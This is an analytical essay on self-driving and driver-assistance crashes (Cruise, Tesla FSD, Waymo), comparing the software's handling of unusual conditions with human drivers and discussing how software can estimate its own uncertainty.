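At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both moved off while a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her 0.78 seconds after she landed, and the Nissan's driver fled.

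Perception worked well at first. The robotaxi had detected the woman more than half a minute earlier and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Prediction was also reasonable, as the paths it gave for her and the Nissan became consistent with a collision. The gap was in planning, where the software checked whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path but did not assess what might happen if they hit each other. The robotaxi sped up from 17.6 mph when the Nissan struck her to 19.1 mph just before it braked.

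Once the woman was tumbling over the Nissan, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It still detected that something was in the space ahead and began to brake, but only a quarter of a second before impact. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent thinks a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and the robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues, however, that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact and failed to recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit.

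Whether a human driver could have stopped in time depends largely on when the response time is counted from. Exponent's calculation counts from no earlier than the moment the Nissan hit the woman. But its own timeline implies that she had stopped in front of the moving Nissan about 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. A driver who took that as a warning could have stopped in time even at the slow end of the range, 4.2 seconds. It is doubtful that ordinary drivers would have done so, since the Nissan's driver had her directly ahead and didn't brake.

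### Twenty feet

After a collision, Cruise's software worked out which side of the car had been hit from the tracked positions of objects just before the impact. By then the woman was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors this part of the software relied on. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

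For a frontal collision, the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Its milder response to a side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that this manoeuvre was meant to enhance safety. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

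The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

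Unstable classification mattered less in San Francisco than in Tempe, because the harm came from the software losing track of the pedestrian's position. Losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference, since Cruise's software, when choosing its response to a collision, treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as it would a person.

Human supervision came too late to help. Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona to help when a car's software couldn't determine what to do. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw and heard the impact, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either to confirm this. In any case, nobody can step in during a pause of less than a tenth of a second. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation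 before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or Cruise should have kept a safety driver on board.

The three questions have different answers for the impact and the dragging. One car rarely knocks a pedestrian into the path of another. If Exponent is right that most human drivers would also have hit her, the impact shows no difference between the robotaxi and a human driver.

The dragging does reveal one. To avoid it, a driver only needed to notice a bump and not know what had caused it, even with no experience of people flying off other cars. Exponent concludes that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman described this sort of ability when he wrote that people grow more cautious as a situation becomes unpredictable. This is the best support for step 3 in either crash, although it rests on expert judgement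 rather than a measurement of what drivers do.

Cruise could also have foreseen the problem, since it had already written rules for what its cars should do after hitting a person. Testers could have laid dummies in front of a car in various positions and checked which side the software reported. Cruise counted more than five million miles of driving before its first pedestrian injury, but those miles gave it very little evidence about what a car would do after hitting someone, because this part of the software matters only after a collision.

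### Bad design and bad management

Defenders of automated driving can say that both crashes show what careless companies did with immature systems, and little about machines in general. For Tempe, the NTSB largely supports them. It gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it lists Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had no safety division at the time. People at the company had also chosen the one-second delay and the rule about tracking history, and could change both.

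The evidence about Cruise's management is less direct. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but its review covered what Cruise disclosed after the crash, not the safety of the cars.

This reading is mostly right about the causes. Neither investigation traced its crash to a shortcut, so neither crash shows learned software failing the way the stars-and-moons network did. But the reading doesn't make the records more informative. A regulator could not have learned from Uber's 50,000 trips alone that the software discarded a pedestrian's previous movements when it changed her label, but a reviewer could have found that rule by reading the design. This favours Koopman and Wagner's proposal to base trust on sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and it means that step 4 is weaker against a machine whose design outsiders have inspected than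 against one with only a score.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. It also allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Each car carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

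Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 290 feet and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid her. This is a fair check that the repairs worked, but weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards, because the engineers already knew what the car would meet.

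The consequences at Cruise fell mainly on the company. California suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023. According to Cruise's summary of the order, one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A safety recall followed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* now lists Tempe as a closed case, and its open cases in April 2026 were two incidents involving Waymo robotaxis.

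## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A machine does far less harm in conditions it can't handle if it detects the problem in time to slow down or hand over to a person. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether software in millions of Teslas fails to detect when it can't handle sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

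Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, needs a driver who stays attentive and ready to intervene, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains. That makes it driver assistance, not an automated driving system. As with Uber's car in Tempe, its record reflects the software and a human supervisor together.

### Cameras and a warning

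FSD uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. Teslas also had a forward radar until the company began phasing it out in 2021. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), engineers reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, overruled them. Musk conceded to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar did more harm than good, which the editor disputes.

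Another, more general argument for relying on cameras is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. At most, this shows that sight can be enough for driving. It doesn't show that a camera system will detect when it can't see, as human drivers usually do.

As Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added a degradation detection system, separate software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Wipers deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, but NHTSA is concerned with conditions the car can't clear for itself, such as fog.

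The warning also has to come early. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², travels about 390 feet before stopping. For her to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the software must warn her at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed.

### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes, in one of which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it closes a case or presses for a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that stage, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death.

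In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found some of these crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of those FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version and is analysing six more recent incidents.

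The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla also did not report the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 until June 27, 2024, a day before it began work on the update. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened a separate audit of Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

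A crash rate would also require the number of miles FSD drives in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather. So the nine crashes show that the detection system can fail, but they don't establish how often it does.

NHTSA's summaries don't show that FSD did worse than a person would have. Low sun dazzles people too, and the summaries don't record what an unassisted driver could have seen in each case. But the conditions were hardly new or unforeseeable. The agency calls them relatively common, and Tesla had built a system to detect them.

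### Tesla's answer so far

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. It asked which conditions the system can't detect, how long it takes to detect the others, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would detect what cameras miss, but the document's contents aren't public.

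Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs past October 2026, lists no new step in the investigation after the March upgrade.

Tesla publicly relies on its overall record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. If both groups drove similar roads, that would be a real advantage. But these figures are averages over all driving, so good results in clear weather could easily hide bad ones in fog.

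Tesla has also made a claim that bears directly on step 4. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, a distance its fleet covers every 3.5 minutes. It concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that pace, the fleet drives roughly 200 million miles a day, so it must have met a great deal of fog and glare, yet the crashes happened in these conditions. Miles help only if the company can find the relevant moments in its data and the software learns the right thing from them. Tesla has admitted to trouble finding those moments.

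Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing in late 2026, may do better. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* lists improved adaptation to bad weather among the changes. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in a measure of critical interventions, but UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the underlying data. If the measure counts the times a driver steps in, it leaves out cases where neither the driver nor the software detected a problem.

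### How software can estimate its own uncertainty

The simplest method uses the network's confidence score. A network that classifies images gives each possible answer i a number zᵢ, then converts the numbers into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the only answers are "clear road" and "vehicle ahead", with scores of 5 and 1. The confidence in "clear road" is then 98.2%. An engineer can have the car warn the driver whenever confidence drops below a threshold, say 90%.

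The shares compare only the answers the network can choose from. If "I can't see" isn't one of them, the network still has to treat a white image as a road or a vehicle, and the image may look much more like an empty road. Training also rewards the network for telling its training examples apart, but doesn't force its scores to shrink on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that a common type of network tends towards complete confidence as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction, because the scores and the gaps between them keep growing. Doubling the scores above to 10 and 2 raises the confidence to 99.97% without adding any information about the road.

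Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. The network condenses each image into a list of numbers f. Engineers record the average list μ for the training images and the matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together, and compute

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

A large d marks an out-of-distribution input, so it can catch an image that the network confidently classifies as a road but that is unlike any road in training. It doesn't measure whether the image is readable. If the training data include thousands of pictures washed out by the sun, another washed-out picture will have a small d even though it contains no information about the car ahead. More examples can train a network to detect vehicles through light haze, but not to detect a vehicle that left no trace in the image.

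To recognize when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, the software needs to check the sensors themselves. It can look for lost contrast or a blocked lens, or compare sensors that fail for different reasons. A radar echo from road that appears empty in the camera image is a warning that one of the two sensors is wrong. Cameras facing the same sun are less useful for checking each other. The ability to check cameras against radar is a better argument for radar than the general claim that more sensors are safer, since Uber's car had both radar and lidar and its software still misinterpreted what they detected.

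In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly altered inputs. The estimates got worse with every method as the alteration grew, although averaging several separately trained networks held up relatively well. Hodge and colleagues (2025) reviewed detection methods for autonomous systems, treating them as support for a safety argument and setting out caveats for engineers who build them in. The methods are useful, but a developer can't add one and assume that the car will detect conditions it can't handle.

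NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust went into the data for two of its detector's components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and where their classification thresholds lie. The questions suggest that these components learned from examples, in which case they too can fail on unfamiliar kinds of poor visibility. NHTSA hasn't said which mechanism failed in the nine crashes.

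### Why not warn more often?

A more sensitive detector would miss less but raise more false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of the minutes when the cameras can't see well enough and wrongly sounds in 1% of the others. If one minute in a thousand is bad, 100,000 minutes of driving would produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the detector.

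A company can respond to false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm or by making the alarm less intrusive. NHTSA has asked Tesla about both, including any changes it made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also came from a worry about false alarms. A quieter alert may be reasonable if the driver is already watching the road, but it is a poor choice if she needs the alert to make her look up.

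Sunlight can also weaken Tesla's driver monitoring, which uses a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, so the car may be unable to check a driver facing a low sun. UA.News reports that version 15 should monitor drivers in hats and sunglasses more often, but relax the checks in its faster driving profiles.

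### People in fog

Human drivers can notice fog without a separate detector. Judging a safe speed in it is a different ability, and experiments on that ability have produced opposite results.

Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* that people judged foggy scenes to be moving more slowly than clear ones. In a driving simulator, people trying to keep to a given speed drove faster as the fog thickened. If real fog has this effect, drivers speed up without knowing it when they should slow down.

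Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, challenged how such experiments had imitated fog. The experiments had reduced contrast equally at all distances, as a dirty windscreen does. In real fog, contrast fades with distance, roughly as e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the thickness of the fog. If contrast falls to 5% at 300 feet, it is still about 74% at 30 feet, so the nearby road, which sweeps past fastest, stays visible. Participants in their study also underestimated speed when contrast was reduced uniformly, but overestimated it and drove more slowly when contrast faded with distance. When the researchers made distant objects clearer than near ones, participants drove faster.

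The later study is the better guide to ordinary fog because it reproduces how fog hides things. It also explains why the earlier result differed. Still, both studies relied on simulators, where a crash is harmless, and measured perceived speed. A driver who slows because the road seems to pass faster is responding to an illusion that happens to help her, which is different from recognising her limits.

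A driver who slows down may still be going too fast to stop within the distance she can see. Suppose she can see 150 feet ahead and slows from 65 to 50 mph. If she reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², she needs about 227 feet to stop. To stop within 150 feet, she would have to drive at 38 mph or less.

Crash data suggest that many drivers don't slow down enough in fog or smoke. *A study on crashes related to visibility obstruction due to fog and smoke* (Abdel-Aty, Ekram and colleagues, 2011) found that Florida crashes in these conditions tended to cause worse injuries and involve more vehicles than those in clear visibility. One would expect pile-ups when drivers follow each other too fast to stop. But the comparison covers only crashes, so it leaves out everyone who slowed down properly or stayed at home.

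People are therefore probably better at recognising their limits in these conditions, but only partly. They can usually tell when they can't see, which Tesla's system failed to do in the crashes under review. They are much less reliable at choosing a safe speed for the visibility, which software could calculate exactly if it had an accurate measure of how far it could see. No study cited here tests drivers and FSD in the same fog, so the size of the human advantage is unknown.

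A supervising driver can't always make up for the software's weaknesses, because he may not know when conditions have impaired it. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog, and that he swerved only at the last moment. He could see the fog, but not whether the cameras could see through it. Drivers have to learn that from alerts, experience and the company, and Tesla had told them that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

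## Waymo's robotaxis in unusual road conditions, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi business. Its record is better evidence about a machine's driving than Uber's or Tesla's, because Waymo publishes its mileage and its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Uber's test cars had a supervisor ready to correct the software's mistakes, and Teslas still do. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but in 2025 and 2026 they drove past stopped school buses, into closed freeway lanes and into floodwater, sometimes after Waymo thought it had fixed the problem.

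### The crash record

The most careful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It compared crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles there without a driver and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

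Companies had to report every crash, however minor, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether it was serious enough to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any size. The researchers were confident that 25 belonged in the comparison, rated another 39 as "maybe" and counted both groups. Waymo's rate would have been about 0.5 per million miles if they had counted only the 25. It would have been well above the human rate if they had counted all 372, but that would compare crashes as minor as a scratched bumper with human crashes reported to the police.

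Waymo's cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers, partly because nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Nobody died in these crashes, but that is weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate. Human drivers in these areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

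Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 170 million miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the company's claim of 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, along with safety advocates' complaints that the data are incomplete. Waymo puts its rate of such crashes at 0.02 per million miles, against 0.22 for human drivers. Over 170 million miles, that would be about three crashes instead of 37. Waymo has since raised its claim to 95% (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its fleet is also growing fast. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, while the crash rate per million miles has been falling.

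The IIHS comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a competent, attentive driver. Still, 68% is a large difference, and studies using other methods also found a difference in the same direction.

### What a crash count leaves out

Crash counts don't include cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child or, as the transport news site Streetsblog points out, blocks an ambulance.

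Waymo's average crash rate can be low even if its cars crash often in unusual situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 runs through an emergency scene or a closed road, and that the cars crash there once every 1,000 miles. That would be about 250 times the average human crash rate, but it would account for only 0.1 of Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles.

The same arithmetic supports Waymo's defenders. If these situations are rare, even very poor driving in them does little harm compared with the crashes avoided everywhere else. This is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all. But a road crew needs to know how the cars will behave around cones, and they can learn almost nothing about that from the average.

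### School buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. A feature of the software keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. As with Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, the failure came from a feature meant to keep the car out of others' way.

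Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, then declared a recall in December. The company knew of no collisions.

Waymo's fix did not end its school bus violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed at least five more after Waymo had assured it of a software fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. According to the article, the districts counted 19 violations in Austin, one of them while a student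 was crossing, and six in Atlanta.

Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody catches it. But the period also includes the start of a new school year, so later changes may well have worked even though the first one didn't.

The cars had met school buses before the August 2025 software release, so the road conditions weren't new. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. Part of the cars' record therefore comes from software they no longer use. A person's record mostly lacks this weakness, because a human driver with years of good driving around school buses doesn't usually lose the habit overnight.

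### The wrong answer in Austin

One violation after the recall had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

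Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed while the car waited for a reply. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and so did the driver behind it. In all, five human drivers and the Waymo car passed the bus illegally during the stop.

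This event does not fit the argument well. Unlike Tesla's software in the crashes under review, Waymo's detected its uncertainty in time, with the car safely stopped, and referred the question to a person. That person should have had the shared perception and common sense that step 3 relies on, but gave the wrong answer.

Investigators are still examining why the assistant answered "No." A driving test doesn't measure how well someone can judge a street in Texas through a connection from Michigan, just as it didn't measure how well someone could supervise Uber's car. A good driver may be an unreliable remote assistant, so Waymo would need separate evidence of how well its assistants perform.

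The design also relied too heavily on a one-word answer from a remote helper. A mistaken "No" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. It would therefore be safer for the car to wait until the stop arms fold away, whatever the answer. Streetsblog recommends that regulators define what a remote helper can authorise and require a log of those authorisations.

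The five human drivers show that people can break a rule every licensed driver knows. They don't prove that people are generally worse at following it, because the NTSB's account doesn't count the drivers who stopped and stayed stopped. Austin may also catch more offenders, both human and robotaxi, than other cities do, since at least this bus carried cameras that photograph passing vehicles.

### Flooded roads

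On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water on faster roads. The filing names only this event, but the recall covered all 3,791 cars with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

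This stopgap narrows the operational design domain, much as night restrictions do for teenage drivers, but doesn't teach the software to stop. It also relies on somebody predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of the South because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The April restrictions apparently hadn't been enough. NHTSA has told the company to file an amended report describing a final remedy.

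People drive into floodwater too, so the event doesn't show that a human driver would have done better. But the hazard was easy to foresee. In 2015, Sivak and Schoettle named flooded roads as a likely problem for self-driving cars. A developer can also test its cars repeatedly on a flooded track.

### A year on the freeway

Freeways were a real change of conditions for Waymo's passenger service. Its driverless cars had not used them at all during the period of the IIHS study. This is how their first year went:

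| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | Waymo opens freeway routes to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles |
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| From April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
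| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts again on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The opening date comes from Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The April to June events come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn counts come from Rivers.

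Waymo says that in the spring events in Phoenix, its software didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it says, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, which can take a car between the cones, or both. The June update was meant to improve recognition, rank construction zones higher among the hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

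Slowing down matters because the cars had been entering these zones at speed. Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco, told CBS News that on a ride in May his car passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, "and it sped up". The update had to add the caution that Koopman attributes to human drivers.

It also failed. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break"). Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

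California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, one day short of a year after the service began. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions" into zones where people are working. CBS News adds that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. Waymo said its cars had not hurt anyone or hit anything on Highway 101. It also suspended freeway service in its other markets, and at the end of November it still had no final remedy for the closed-lane defect.

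Roadworks are common, and most drivers get past them without entering the closed part. Eleven incidents in under six weeks could be a high rate or a low one, depending on how many construction zones Waymo's cars passed correctly. Only Waymo is likely to have that number, and nobody has published it or how often human drivers stray into construction zones.

Five of the six Phoenix events in the table fell on one day, as did all seven Bay Area entries. These dates support Koopman's warning that computer drivers all react the same way. Human drivers are sometimes misled in a group too, but each has a separate chance of noticing the cones.

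### An officer out of sight

The other recall of November 2026 followed a collision on May 8 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to Waymo's filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. When passing traffic briefly hid the officer and the junction appeared clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

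Two different rules would explain why the car stopped in the first place:

- Wait while an officer is signalling you to stop.
- Once an officer has stopped you, wait until an officer waves you on.

Both rules produce the same behaviour while the officer stays in view, so ordinary encounters, however many, can't show which one the car follows. The rules produce different behaviour when a lorry passes between the car and the officer. The stars-and-moons network posed the same problem. AutoSpies infers that the car "apparently forgot" its instruction. That would fit the first rule, but it doesn't establish whether the software learned such a rule or an engineer wrote it.

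A person hardly needs to be taught the second rule, because she understands that the officer wanted her to wait for a reason, and that the reason still applies when a lorry gets in the way. This is the strongest support for step 3 in Waymo's record, because the ability comes from understanding another person's intentions and a driving test rarely checks it. Some human drivers surely creep forward in the same position, but there is no figure for how often.

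The traffic break on Highway 280 is similar. Many drivers have never seen one, but when patrol cars spread across the lanes with their lights on, anyone who considers what the police are trying to do can work it out fairly easily.

This scenario was also foreseeable. The Scientific American essay on driving tests for software had proposed a test in which police officers contradict the traffic lights, though it would have missed this failure if the officer stayed visible. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update is too recent for anyone outside the company to tell whether it works.

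### Are emergency scenes edge cases?

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers of driverless cars, complaining that the cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (quoted in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). He called on companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and announced meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

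Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* describes Waymo as the obvious target of Morrison's letter. It quotes the letter's central claim that failure to handle an emergency scene "represents a functional insufficiency" and that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Waymo declined to comment. NHTSA often opens formal investigations into similar concerns but had not opened one into this issue.

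Whether Morrison is right depends on whose experience we count. A single driver may meet a road full of fire engines only a few times in her life, but a fleet of several thousand cars will meet such scenes routinely. Emergency scenes can also be rare in the training data, which makes them edge cases in the engineers' sense, yet common enough on the road that the developer should have collected examples. In that case, Morrison argues, the developer can't use the lack of data as an excuse.

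His letter also changes what these failures are evidence of. If emergency scenes are a normal part of city driving, a car that can't handle them is not good enough at part of its usual job, rather than failing in new conditions. The failures then give little support to the claim that machines fail badly when conditions change. They do support the more modest claim that a machine can keep an excellent crash rate for a long time despite a serious weakness in ordinary work.

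### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a widely reported crash in which the comparison with a human driver may favour the machine. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and hurried across the road, passing in front of that car and behind a large sport utility vehicle. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

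Waymo claims that its car did better than an attentive human driver would have. This is plausible if the comparison starts when the girl came into view. At 17 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 37 feet before braking, and needs about 51 feet in total to stop if the car then slows at 7 m/s². Software that reacts in half a second needs about 26 feet with the same braking.

But a driver could also have slowed down earlier. At 10 mph, the same person with the same reaction time stops in about 27 feet, almost as short a distance as the fast software needs at 17 mph. There were good reasons to slow down. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet before the point of impact. Waymo's claim about attentive drivers therefore depends on whether being attentive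 includes anticipating hazards. As in the Cruise crash, the result depends on the moment at which the comparison begins.

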